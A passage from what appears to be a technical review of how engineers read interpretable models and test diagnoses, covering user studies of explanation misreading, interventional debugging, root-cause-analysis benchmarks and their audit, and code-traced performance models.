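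Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether extra explanatory material increases trust even when it is irrelevant. Their model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, using the one-sentence rule that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate only because nearly all the candidates in the data had passed. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

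None of the 83 participants saw the rule. One group saw a candidate's details, the model's prediction and basic information about the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores. The additional information was correct but did not show how the model worked.

The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups, and reported more trust in the model than the first group did. Nobody worked out the full rule, but 12 of 28 people in the first group mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups.

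The experiment shows why the amount of detail in a diagnostic dashboard is a poor guide to whether the model is sound. It does not show how people would respond to the rule itself, because Correll and colleagues deliberately left out the information that would have exposed the model.

Knowing the subject does not always prevent this kind of trust. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested concept bottleneck models with experts and lay people. Experts who could not correct the concepts agreed with the model's predictions 81% of the time, 11 points above its accuracy. Experts who could correct them agreed with its initial predictions 66% of the time, 4 points below its accuracy. The ability to make corrections may have encouraged these experts to examine the predictions more critically. Correcting concepts made lay people agree with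 the model more, but did not always improve their answers.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

A reader can also understand everything an explanation shows and then draw a further conclusion from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this with logistic regressions and decision trees. Every explanation was faithful to the model, so any mistake came from the reader. The 200 participants were lay people in the United Kingdom, and the models predicted the risk of a chronic disease.

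Each participant saw four explanations:

- The model itself, as an equation with a table of coefficients or as a tree diagram.
- A bar chart of how important each input was to the model overall.
- A map of how one person's prediction would change as two inputs changed.
- A counterfactual, which stated the smallest change that would give a person a different result.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the two could be judged true or false from the explanation. With the bar chart, for instance, one statement was that increasing body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. This was impossible to infer because the chart showed how much each input mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

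When the explanation contained the answer, people were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They were much worse at recognising when they could not infer the answer. The best result was 39%, with counterfactuals, while random guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations that are easiest to understand are also the most misleading, but their results do not establish that simplifying a model into a chart makes readers more likely to draw unsupported conclusions. On the statements that people could not infer, they did significantly worse with the bar chart and the map than with the counterfactual. They did not do significantly worse with the bar chart and the map than with the model itself, which they found hard to understand.

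Participants drew unsupported conclusions more often from decision trees than from logistic regressions. For example, they tended to assume that the input tested at the top of a tree was the most important, which is not always true. With the bar chart and the model itself, participants who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine lay people about explanations of a neural network's credit decisions. Four of them thought the sign of an input's contribution showed whether the applicant should raise or lower that input. One looked at three negative contributions and reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them".

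A simple example shows why this reasoning fails. In a linear formula, an input's contribution is its coefficient times its distance from the average. Suppose an engineer sees that buffer size contributes −10 to a program's predicted throughput, and the average buffer size is 10. Either of these formulas could be responsible:

| Coefficient on buffer size | Current buffer size | Contribution | Change in prediction if buffer size rises by 1 |
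|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 × (5 − 10) = −10 | +2 |
| −2 | 15 | −2 × (15 − 10) = −10 | −2 |

Increasing the buffer size would raise the prediction in the first case and lower it in the second. The engineer can avoid this mistake by looking at the coefficient, or at the curve if the model is a GAM. But either one only shows how the prediction would change. If a confounder has distorted the coefficient, actual throughput may move the other way.

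Researchers make similar mistakes in print. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published papers, including that an input caused a prediction, that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its contribution, and that the input with the larger contribution matters more in the real world. None of these claims follows from the contributions without strong assumptions about how the data arose. In the example, buffer size contributes −10, but one more unit of it always raises or lowers the prediction by 2.

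People may also invent a cause to make sense of a chart. In the 2020 survey, one participant approved of the model because it predicted higher incomes for widowed people, who the participant thought were more likely to inherit assets. An engineer could just as easily come up with a reason why more cache misses might increase throughput. These are individual examples, and none of the experiments measured how often readers turn a correct description of a model into a causal claim about the world.

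### Ways of presenting a model that reduce mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a simple remedy in their fourth experiment. Half the participants saw a message with the unusual apartments, which said that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take this into account. These participants corrected the model's high prices more than the others did. Seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference (p = 0.996 for one apartment and 0.101 for the other), although the second result does not rule out a small effect.

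The message pointed directly to what the model had handled badly. A diagnostic tool could give a similar warning when a server has a combination of settings that is rare in the logs, but it usually could not identify which setting matters. Such a warning would also miss errors on ordinary inputs.

Asking people for their own estimate first may help too. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the price of every apartment before they knew that there would be a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how much people moved towards the model as

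weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-input formula and people who used the eight-input model without seeing its coefficients. On the unusual apartments, people who saw the formula now corrected the model about as much as people who did not see it.

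Making an estimate first may have led people to look more closely at each apartment. But this experiment also had a shorter training phase and did not ask people to guess the model's prediction, so the improvement may have had other causes. The researchers recommend testing the idea directly. They also suggest, but did not test, hiding a model's formula until the user asks to see it.

An engineer could apply the same idea by writing down the likely causes of a failure and the expected sign of each coefficient before opening the diagnostic model. A surprising coefficient would then be harder to explain away. The engineer's expectations could also be wrong, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate both the expectations and the model.

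Giving people more explanations seems less useful. After Xuan and colleagues showed their nine interviewees three kinds of explanation together, many kept relying on the one they found most intuitive. Some treated agreement between two charts as confirmation, even though one could not be used to answer the question.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that explains a chart's limits when a user asks a question the chart cannot answer. They tested it online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Participants saw either a chart of each input's contribution to a prediction or a set of curves showing how the prediction would change as each input changed. They then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help.

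| Help during the learning phase | Correct answers, contribution chart | Correct answers, curves |
|---|---|---|
| A short description only | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Chatbot that also supplied a suitable explanation | 76.0% | 72.0% |

For six of the ten questions, the right answer was "cannot tell" because the chart did not contain the needed information. With the contribution chart, the full chatbot also raised accuracy on the other four questions, from 67.6% to 80.4%. A general habit of answering "cannot tell" would not produce that gain. Together with the overall scores, these figures imply that accuracy on the six unanswerable questions rose from about 37% to 73%.

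The chatbot groups also had more practice, which may explain some of the improvement. They had to ask at least ten questions during the learning phase, and their sessions lasted five to six minutes longer on average.

### Whether experience protects engineers

In the 2020 survey, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable, but the correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27). But one participant with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the nonsensical charts, while another with two months' experience was worried by the jump in predicted income in the late thirties.

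The 2024 experiment found no overall link between experience and satisficing. People who had spent more time using interpretability tools were less likely to choose the wrong answer that looked most obvious on the chart, but experience accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Accurate participants tended to be less confident in their answers and more likely to suspect errors in the data.

Understanding the explanation may therefore matter more than years of experience. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five tools for explaining biased models, including SHAP, on people without expertise in machine learning. Those who understood the charts better noticed more bias and trusted the models less. When the researchers made the charts easier to understand, trust fell, which suggests that better understanding caused the scepticism.

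None of these experiments followed engineers as they debugged a real system over days or weeks. The two studies by Kaur and colleagues come closest, because their participants worked with machine learning and the data contained realistic faults. But those participants had no failure to investigate. An engineer whose server has just crashed knows something is wrong, so may be more suspicious of an odd curve. The engineer can also ask colleagues, inspect the code and test a fix, any of which might reveal a mistake that would go unnoticed in a short survey.

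Other differences make debugging harder. Most adults know enough about income to find a jump at exactly age 38 strange, and enough about apartments to question a third bathroom. Few engineers have equally firm expectations about how buffer size should interact with video bitrate. Real diagnostic models can also have many more terms than the formulas in these experiments. Lay people's error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often engineers will misread a model, though either group could make the same mistakes.

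In the apartment experiments, the researchers themselves debugged the model successfully. They noticed the large coefficient on bathrooms, realised that the model would overprice small apartments with several bathrooms, and used such apartments to expose the fault. They point out that this would have been harder if the formula had been hidden. The participants saw the same coefficient, but they were trying to estimate a price, while the researchers were looking for cases where the model would fail.

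## Testing a diagnosis with interventions and planted faults

A coefficient, curve or concept score can suggest a cause to an engineer. To confirm it, the engineer changes that cause, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the failure stops. The logs were not enough to choose between the four queue formulas, but one such test on a server was. Real systems have many more possible causes, and each test takes time, so engineers need an efficient order for testing them. They also need to know how far to trust the tools that suggest causes. Researchers measure this by planting faults whose causes they already know.

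### Switching off suspects in groups

Fariha and colleagues developed Adaptive Interventional Debugging (AID) for programs that sometimes crash and sometimes succeed on the same input. It starts with the conditions that statistical debugging links to the failure, and keeps only those that occurred in every failed run and in no successful run. AID then proceeds as follows:

1. It orders the conditions by time. If condition A comes before condition B in every run that contains both, AID draws an arrow from A to B. The resulting causal graph is only approximate, because an earlier condition need not cause a later one.
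2. It switches off a group of conditions by forcing the program to behave as it did in successful runs, then runs the program again several times. To switch off a data race, for example, it puts a lock around the code that the two threads share. If a method finishes too early, it inserts a delay.
3. If the program still fails, AID discards the whole group. If the failure stops, at least one condition in the group is a cause, so AID splits the group and tests again.
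4. It also checks later conditions that it did not switch off. If one of them still occurs after the failure has stopped, or disappears while the failure continues, AID discards it too.

Suppose a crash has eight suspected conditions, labelled A to H in order of time, and only C matters.

| Round | Conditions switched off | Result | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | No crash | A, B, C, D |
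| 2 | A, B | Crash | C, D |
| 3 | C | No crash | C |

Each round halves the number of suspect conditions, so eight conditions take log₂ 8 = 3 rounds and 64 would take six. Testing eight conditions one at a time could take seven rounds.

The order of the conditions matters when the root cause acts through another condition. Suppose C causes F, and F crashes the program. Switching off either one stops the crash, so an engineer who began with E to H could mistake F for the root cause and never test C. AID avoids this by testing the earlier half first. It then keeps testing until it finds every step between the root cause and the crash, which takes more rounds but shows how the failure happens.

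Fariha and colleagues applied AID to six programs with known intermittent failures. Three were internal Microsoft systems, and the other three were open-source or built on open-source or public services.

| Program | Suspected conditions | Conditions on the causal path | Rounds with AID | Worst case for group testing without the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Npgsql | 14 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Kafka application | 72 | 5 | 17 | 33 |
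| Cosmos DB application | 64 | 7 | 15 | 42 |
| Data-centre network | 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Build and test platform | 25 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Health reporting | 93 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

In the Kafka application, which passes messages between programs, AID found the root cause after seven rounds and needed ten more to work out the rest of the path. A child thread ran too slowly, so the main thread disposed of a shared object before the child tried to use it. In all six cases, AID's explanation matched the developers' own or the developers confirmed it. The reduction in rounds shown in the table is less certain, because the table compares the rounds AID actually used with the most the other method could need.

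### When switching off a condition is a fair test

AID needs a failure that recurs. A single crash is enough to discard a group of conditions, but a run without a crash may just be luck. If a program normally crashes in half its runs, five clean runs in a row have a 3% chance of happening by luck. If it crashes in one run in ten, getting that chance below 5% takes 29 clean runs. Each round of testing a rare failure therefore takes many runs.

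The engineer must also be able to change one condition without disturbing the others. Fariha and colleagues give the example of two database methods that fail. One looks up the average salary, and AID can safely make it return the value from a successful run. The other updates a salary, and making it return "OK" without updating anything could cause a new failure elsewhere. AID relies on developers to mark the methods it can safely override, and leaves out conditions it cannot change safely. With timing faults, a delay that an engineer inserts to test one condition may also change when other threads run, and so stop the crash for an unrelated reason.

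AID also assumes that each failure has one root cause, which always leads to the failure through the same steps. Suppose a full disk and an expired certificate occur together, and either can crash the program alone. The program would still crash after AID switched off either one, so AID would discard both in turn. Fariha and colleagues cite studies suggesting that a single condition can describe most concurrency bugs, and AID can combine conditions that cause a failure only together. If none of the recorded conditions describes the root cause, AID can only find the recorded condition closest to it on the path to the failure.

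### Interventions simulated in a model

Engineers often cannot rerun a live cloud service with parts of it switched off. They can instead fit a model to past measurements and use it to calculate what would have happened if one value had been normal. The result can be wrong because failures are rare, so most of those measurements come from normal operation.

Suppose a program's latency in milliseconds equals its memory use in gigabytes, up to 10 GB. Above 10 GB the server has to use its much slower disk, and each further gigabyte adds 5 ms. The training data contain only values below 10 GB, so the fitted formula is

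latency = memory

A memory leak raises memory use to 30 GB. Latency reaches 10 + 5 × 20 = 110 ms, which triggers an alert set at 20 ms. The engineer wants to know whether latency would have been normal at 5 GB. On the real server it would have been 5 ms.

The usual method, a counterfactual calculation, keeps whatever the formula could not explain about the incident:

estimated latency = f(5) + [110 − f(30)] = 5 + 80 = 85 ms

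At 85 ms the alert would still have gone off, so the calculation rules out the memory leak, which was the real cause. The error comes from f(30). The formula was accurate up to 10 GB, but no data supported its prediction at 30 GB.

Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis Using In-Distribution Interventions*, avoid evaluating the formula at 30. Their method replaces the unexplained 80 ms with an amount that is typical of normal operation. If the formula is usually accurate to within 1 ms, the estimate is

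estimated latency = f(5) + typical error = 4 to 6 ms

and the method correctly identifies the leak. It accepts a variable as the root cause if it meets two conditions. The variable must be abnormal while the variables that directly influence it are normal, and returning it to a normal value must also return the outcome to normal.

The replacement is safe only if nothing else unusual happened. If a separate network fault had added the 80 ms, latency would have stayed at 85 ms after the engineer fixed the leak, and the counterfactual calculation would have been right. Nagalapatti and colleagues derived limits on the error of both methods. The limit for the counterfactual calculation grows with the difference between normal and abnormal data, while the limit for their own method depends on how much the outcome normally varies for reasons the model leaves out. Their method was more accurate than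 the existing methods they compared it with on simulated systems and on PetShop, a set of performance problems in a cloud application, but they also simulated systems where the counterfactual calculation did better.

Both methods need a causal graph, which Nagalapatti and colleagues take from records of which services call each other. If the graph is wrong, or the model omits a confounder, as the first cache formula did, the simulation will contain the same error. Simulation is therefore better suited to choosing which change to try first, as Unicorn does before measuring the change on the real system.

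For a deployed model, the simulated and real interventions are the same, so correcting a concept score shows directly what the system would answer.

### Planting faults in cloud services

An intervention can confirm one diagnosis, but measuring how often a diagnostic method is right requires many failures with known causes. Researchers create these failures by planting faults, as they did with the census data in the user studies. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* describes RCAEval, a benchmark of 735 such failures in three demonstration applications. Two are online shops, Online Boutique with 12 services and Sock Shop with 15, and the third is Train Ticket, a booking system with 64.

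The researchers sent each application a steady stream of requests and recorded its normal behaviour. They then introduced a fault into one service by overloading its processor, memory, disk or network connections, delaying or dropping its network traffic, or adding a common bug to its code, such as a missing function call. A diagnostic method receives the measurements from before and after the fault and ranks the possible causes. The usual score counts how often the faulty service ranks first or near the top. It does not measure whether the method can identify what is wrong with that service.

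The evaluation of nine methods for learning causal graphs and 21 methods for diagnosing failures used simulated data and an early part of this benchmark. Most of the results date from 2024. The researchers knew the true graph for the simulated data, so they could give each learned graph an F1 score, which is 1 if the graph contains every correct arrow and no others. No method scored above 0.54 with default settings.

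For diagnosis, the main score is the share of cases in which the damaged service is among the top *k* suspects, averaged over *k* = 1 to 5. Random guessing among 12 services should score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / (5 × 12) = 0.25. The table shows scores for a selection of methods on processor overloads. Some methods need to be told when the failure began, and the last column shows their scores when the time they were given was 60 seconds late.

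| Method | Learns a causal graph | Online Boutique | Train Ticket | Train Ticket, start time 60 seconds late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 0.25 | 0.07 | Not needed |
| PC with PageRank | Yes | 0.34 | 0.07 | Not needed |
| CausalRCA | Yes | 0.97 | 0.53 | Not needed |
| RCD | Yes, in small parts | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| CIRCA | Yes | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0 |
| NSigma | No | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
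| BARO | No | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

One approach uses PC to build a graph from tests of independence, then PageRank to find the most influential variable in it. This and several other approaches that learn a full graph mostly did about as well as random choice. The two best methods on Train Ticket, NSigma and BARO, do not use a graph. NSigma measures how many standard deviations each value has moved from its normal average, and BARO makes a similar comparison with medians. Both took about a hundredth of a second per case, while CausalRCA took 22 minutes on Train Ticket and CIRCA took more than an hour.

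NSigma performs badly when the start time is set too late, because part of the failure is then mixed into the "normal" data. Suppose a processor runs at 20% for ten minutes, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and then jumps to 90%. The jump is 35 standard deviations. If the normal data also include one minute at 90%, their average rises to about 26% and their standard deviation to about 20 points, so the same jump is only about 3 standard deviations. BARO is less affected because it uses the median, which barely moves.

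The thesis's author also helped develop BARO, so an independent comparison is valuable. The planted faults may also favour simple methods. Overloading a service's processor directly raises that service's processor reading, and a rule that looks for large changes can easily find this. Results on simulated data varied with the simulator. RCD scored 0.89 on ten-variable data from its own developers' simulator and 0.28 on similar data from CIRCA's, while BARO scored 0.22 on the first and 0.92 on the second.

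The largest change is not always at the root cause. If a service calls a database nine times for each request and every call becomes 10 ms slower, the service becomes 90 ms slower. Suppose the call times normally vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 2 ms. The standard deviation of their total is then 2 × √9 = 6 ms, so the slowdown is 5 standard deviations for the database and 15 for the service.

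*Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (Pham, 2026) tries to distinguish a damaged service from one that is merely waiting for another. It separates internal measurements, such as memory use, from external ones that other services can observe, such as response time. A waiting service should have abnormal external measurements but normal internal ones. Adding the two kinds of score put the damaged service first in 68% of cases on RCAEval, averaged over the 11 types of fault. This is a relative improvement of 21% over the best of 12 other methods, which implies about 56% for that method. But the expected separation failed in about a third of cases. For instance, heavier traffic can raise the processor use of a healthy service.

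### An audit of the benchmarks

Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, checked how well such results hold up from one application to another. They ran 16 methods on 11 applications or traffic scenarios from three benchmarks: RCAEval, PetShop and OpenRCA. Ten methods came from research papers, and three were basic methods that PetShop supplies for comparison. The other three were simple rules:

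- Choose the measurement that has moved furthest from normal.
- Choose the service with the most measurements more than three standard deviations from normal.
- Rank components by their largest relative change, after discarding changes below a threshold.

The table compares the best published method for each benchmark with the best simple rule or supplied method. For RCAEval and PetShop, the score is the share of cases in which the method ranked the correct cause first. For OpenRCA, methods must also identify the reason and time of the failure, and they can earn partial credit.

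| Application or scenario | Cases | Best published method | Best simple rule or supplied method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAEval, Online Boutique | 125 | 0.736 | 0.728 |
| RCAEval, Sock Shop | 125 | 0.848 | 0.928 |
| RCAEval, Train Ticket | 125 | 0.560 | 0.424 |
| OpenRCA, Bank | 136 | 0.160 | 0.172 |
| OpenRCA, Market-1 | 70 | 0.057 | 0.161 |
| OpenRCA, Market-2 | 78 | 0.106 | 0.200 |
| OpenRCA, Telecom | 51 | 0.193 | 0.242 |
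| PetShop, high traffic | 26 | 0.308 | 0.731 |
| PetShop, low traffic | 26 | 0.385 | 0.577 |
| PetShop, first temporal scenario | 8 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| PetShop, second temporal scenario | 8 | 0.625 | 0.875 |

The published methods led in only two of the 11 rows. Simple rules beat all of them on Sock Shop and the four OpenRCA applications, and PetShop's supplied methods beat them in its four scenarios. Some of these leads are small. In the two temporal scenarios, which have eight cases each, they amount to one case and two cases. On OpenRCA, Hu and colleagues had to write their own program to turn each method's ranking into an answer, and a different program might have changed the scores. Even so, the table gives an engineer little reason to use a complicated causal method before trying a simple rule.

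The audit also found that a method can fail completely and still produce a normal-looking diagnosis. CausalRCA ranks the variables in its causal graph using a function from a software library, but a newer version of the library had removed that function. CausalRCA caught the resulting error and returned the variables in the order of the input columns. Hu and colleagues discovered this by shuffling the columns. The ranking matched the column order in all 30 test cases with the newer library and never did with the older one. The benchmark's maintainers have since fixed the problem. An engineer can run the same check on any diagnostic tool, since shuffling the columns should not change the diagnosis.

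Errors in the data caused similar failures. A duplicated column heading in 50 of the Online Boutique files made CIRCA return the column order in 49 cases, and removing the duplicate raised its accuracy on that application from 0.432 to 0.672. RCAEval also supplied two tables of measurements for each Sock Shop and Train Ticket failure, one with several hundred columns or more and the other much smaller. On Sock Shop, CIRCA beat RCD by 31.5 percentage points with the small table and lost by 9.6 points with the large one. Hu and colleagues had initially used the large table, and noticed this only because BARO's scores differed from those its developers had reported.

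Adding measurements can also make a method that works well less accurate. RCAEval's second set of failures came from the same three applications, but its data included disk activity for every service. On Online Boutique, BARO's accuracy dropped from 0.736 to 0.144 because it ranked the database's disk activity first in 77 of 90 cases, whichever fault the researchers had planted. The damaged service was still among its top three candidates in 88% of cases. A benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how a tool will perform on an engineer's own system, where the applications and measurements will differ. Planting a few faults in a test copy of that system would provide more relevant evidence.

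### What drove a diagnosis and what explains the fault

Planting a fault lets researchers check whether a tool named the right cause, but it may not let them check whether the tool gave the right reasons. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* with DEFault++, a tool that diagnoses faults in transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. They planted faults in seven models to create a benchmark of 5,556 labelled training runs.

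DEFault++ measures how each part of the transformer behaves during training and sorts the measurements into 12 or 13 groups, such as attention and training dynamics. For each root cause, it calculates the average pattern across the training examples. It then diagnoses a new run by finding the closest pattern. Because the distance to a pattern is a sum over the groups, the tool can also show how much each group *g* contributed to the choice:

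contribution(g) = distance(g) to the second-closest pattern − distance(g) to the closest pattern

Suppose the attention measurements are at a distance of 1 from the closest pattern and 5 from the second-closest, and the training measurements are at distances of 2 and 3 from those patterns. Attention then contributes 5 − 1 = 4 and training contributes 3 − 2 = 1, for a total lead of 5. DEFault++ would report attention as the main evidence for its diagnosis.

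To test these explanations, Jahan and colleagues removed the two highest-ranked groups from each case and recalculated the lead. The lead shrank more than when they removed two random groups. This is evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model, meaning that the highlighted groups influenced the tool's decision. However, the result follows partly from the ranking method, because the tool ranks groups by their contribution to that same lead. In the example, removing attention would reduce the lead from 5 to 1 even if the diagnosis were wrong.

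The test cannot show that the highlighted groups explain the fault, because the benchmark records the root cause of each planted fault but not which groups of measurements should reveal it. Jahan and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not establish the true causal explanation.

A real bug provides somewhat better evidence. A software library had merged three layers of a model into one to make it faster. Users who then fine-tuned the model were updating the old layers, which no longer affected its output, so training appeared normal but did not change the model's behaviour. DEFault++ named the correct root cause and assigned 73% of the importance to two groups that measure how those layers align and how much training updates them. The developers fixed the bug by making the updates reach the layer in use, which supports this explanation.

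Other real bugs were harder to diagnose. Jahan and colleagues reproduced 11 of them, including one that crashed before DEFault++ could take any measurements. The tool detected eight and assigned all eight to the correct part of the transformer, but it identified the right root cause for only four. On the planted faults, its F1 score for root causes was about 0.85 to 0.87. The sample of real bugs is small, but the difference suggests that planted faults may be easier to diagnose than those developers encounter.

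A wrong diagnosis can still help people choose the correct repair. Jahan and colleagues asked 21 people to choose repairs for four of the real bugs, with or without the tool's diagnosis. In three of the four cases, the tool had identified the right part of the transformer but the wrong root cause. People chose the correct repair for those three bugs 79% of the time with the diagnosis (26 of 33 answers) and 53% without it (16 of 30). The diagnosis probably helped by showing them which part to inspect. A tool's usefulness to developers is therefore poor evidence that it has found the root cause.

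### Stating a diagnosis so that a test can refute it

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an interpretation is useful for debugging only if a test could prove it wrong. They say it must identify a cause that stays the same across cases, predict the effect of changing that cause, and specify in advance what would count as success or failure.

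The diagnosis of the Npgsql crash, a data race on one array index, meets this standard. A lock that prevents the race should stop the crash, and any crash with the lock in place would refute the diagnosis. "Load affects delay" is much harder to refute, because an engineer could count almost any change in the server as a change in load. A better claim would be that reducing the queue by one, with the request rate held fixed, will reduce delay by 2.

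Lee and colleagues, who focus mainly on explanations of what happens inside neural networks, find that many fall short in one of three ways. Changing the supposed cause may affect several behaviours at once, it may work on some inputs and fail on others, or several internal features could each explain the behaviour. They imagine a translation model whose training data include no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. If one of its neurons responds to the male doctors, the data can't show whether it detects doctors or men. The queue formulas had the same problem, and a similar remedy is to test the neuron on a man who is not a doctor.

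This standard is demanding for a complicated system, where a real cause may act only in combination with others. A prediction could then fail because the engineer has overlooked one of the necessary conditions. The engineer can add the missing condition to the diagnosis, derive a new prediction, and test it in the same way.

### Language models as diagnosticians

Language models can also diagnose faults and generate explanations in plain language. Like any chain of thought, these explanations may not describe how the model reached its diagnosis, so they do not make the model interpretable.

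*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) examined such reasoning in 48,000 simulated failure scenarios with six open-source models. In each scenario, a model received the alerts from one fault and a description of how the system's components were connected. It had to name the likely faulty components, the type of fault and the path by which it had spread. In some versions of the test the model had to answer at once, while in others it could look up components and connections step by step but had to give a reason for every lookup.

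Scoring the path matters because a model can name the right component after following the wrong route through the system. Riddell and colleagues also listed 16 common reasoning failures and used another language model to find them in the written steps. Some of these failures predicted whether the final diagnosis would be correct, so reading the steps can help an engineer decide which diagnoses to check first.

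A mistake in a model's written reasoning may not have caused its wrong diagnosis. An engineer could test this by correcting the faulty step, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether the diagnosis changes. To find out whether the component named in the diagnosis caused the failure, the engineer still has to repair or replace it and rerun the system.

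## Building a readable model of a software system

An engineer can test a suspected cause by intervention only if they can change it. Configuration options suit this well because they have names and anyone can switch them on and off. A useful performance-influence model needs enough measurements to estimate each option's effect on performance. It should also predict about as well as an opaque model, since a formula that predicts badly has probably left out something important. Researchers have found that taking part of the model's structure from the program's code often lets them meet these requirements with fewer measurements.

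### Too many configurations to measure

A program with 20 on-off options has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations. At one minute per run, measuring all of them would take two years. A formula that gave every combination of options its own effect would have just as many coefficients, so fitting it would require measuring every configuration. If only single options and pairs of options matter, the formula has 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 coefficients, and 211 well-chosen configurations could be enough. Practical methods therefore assume that few options interact.

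The assumption is risky if the analyst has to guess how many options can interact. Velez, Jamshidi and colleagues (*ConfigCrusher*, 2019) studied a Java version of the Unix command Sort, in which eight of the 12 options jointly affected one region of the code. They fitted a linear formula to measurements of 79 configurations that covered every pair of options, but its predictions were off by 653% on average. Their tool, ConfigCrusher, analyses the code to find which options can interact, so it measured all 256 combinations of the eight options. This took 3.7 hours instead of 1.4, and the average error was 1.6%. The method saves no measurements when every option interacts with every other, as in a small elevator simulation they also tested.

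### Tracing options through the code

Velez, Jamshidi and colleagues (2021), in *White-Box Analysis over Machine Learning*, describe ConfigCrusher's successor, Comprex, which builds a model in four steps:

1. It tags each option's value when the program loads it, and follows the tag through the program. If a branch or loop depends on a tagged value, the option can affect that region of the code. In Comprex, each region is a method, one of the named blocks of code that make up a Java program.
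2. It picks a small set of configurations that covers the relevant combinations of options in every region. Each run passes through many regions, so a single run can test different options in different places.
3. It runs the program in those configurations and records the time spent in each region.
4. It writes a small linear formula for each region and adds these up to get a formula for the whole program.

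Their example program has four options, A to D, and therefore 16 configurations. Tracing shows that the method "main" depends on A, "foo" on A and B, and "bar" on A and C. Option D affects none of them. Four runs are enough to measure all these effects, in seconds:

| Options switched on | main | foo | bar | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 20 | 23 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 15 | 18 |
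| A, B and C | 2 | 4 | 60 | 66 |

In bar, A adds 15 seconds to the initial 5 and C adds 10. With both switched on, bar takes 60 seconds, which is 30 more than these effects explain. The formulas are

main = 3 − A

foo = A + 3AB

bar = 5 + 15A + 10C + 30AC

whole program = 8 + 15A + 10C + 3AB + 30AC

An engineer with only the times for the whole program could not have worked this out from four runs. The last run takes 33 seconds longer than the separate effects of A and C explain, and any part of that could come from B or from an interaction. Timing each method shows that 3 of those seconds are spent in foo and 30 in bar. Reading the code then shows that the 30 seconds arise because A makes the program call bar more often and C makes each call slower.

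ConfigCrusher traces options by analysing the code without running it. This works for small programs, but for some larger ones the analysis ran out of memory or failed to finish within four hours, even on a server with 512 gigabytes of memory. Comprex traces options while the program runs, which makes the program 26 to 300 times slower. It therefore does the tracing on a smaller task, such as inserting fewer entries into a database, and then measures running times on the full task.

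Tracing a smaller task instead of the full one may miss some interactions. In the search library Lucene, Velez and colleagues found eight methods whose times varied suspiciously between runs that should have matched. They repeated the tracing on the full task, which took 11 hours instead of 29 minutes but reduced the error only from 8.0% to 7.4%.

### Cost and accuracy compared with learned models

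Velez and colleagues compared Comprex with models learned from 200 randomly chosen configurations of four Java programs. They tested the predictions on 2,000 random configurations. Comprex's times below include tracing and measurement, and its errors are corrected for the time the measuring tool adds.

| Program | Configurations Comprex measured | Time, Comprex | Time to measure 200 random configurations | Error, Comprex | Error, linear regression | Error, random forest |
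|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucene | 26 | 44 min | 1.8 h | 3.2% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| H2 | 64 | 32 min | 1.1 h | 2.9% | 93.9% | 0.7% |
| Berkeley DB | 144 | 41 min | 36 min | 5.0% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| Density Converter | 88 | 25 min | 40 min | 9.4% | 434.5% | 5.5% |

Comprex was much more accurate than linear regression on every program except Lucene. The random forest was the most accurate on all four programs, by 2 to 4 percentage points over Comprex, but it has a hundred or more trees, too many for a person to read at once.

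The random forest sometimes needed fewer than 200 configurations. With 50, it had an error of 0.4% on Lucene after 27 minutes and 1.1% on H2 after 16 minutes, making it faster and more accurate than Comprex on both systems. On Density Converter, which converts images to different sizes, its error with 50 configurations was 60%. An engineer who only wants predictions may still prefer to start with a random forest and measure more configurations if it does badly.

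Comprex adds an explanation that engineers can trace to the code. Its formulas had between 16 and 72 terms that mattered, and Velez and colleagues could trace the effects to between 5 and 24 regions in each program. They cite interviews in which developers understood formulas with a few dozen terms, so the 72 terms for Density Converter may be too many to understand.

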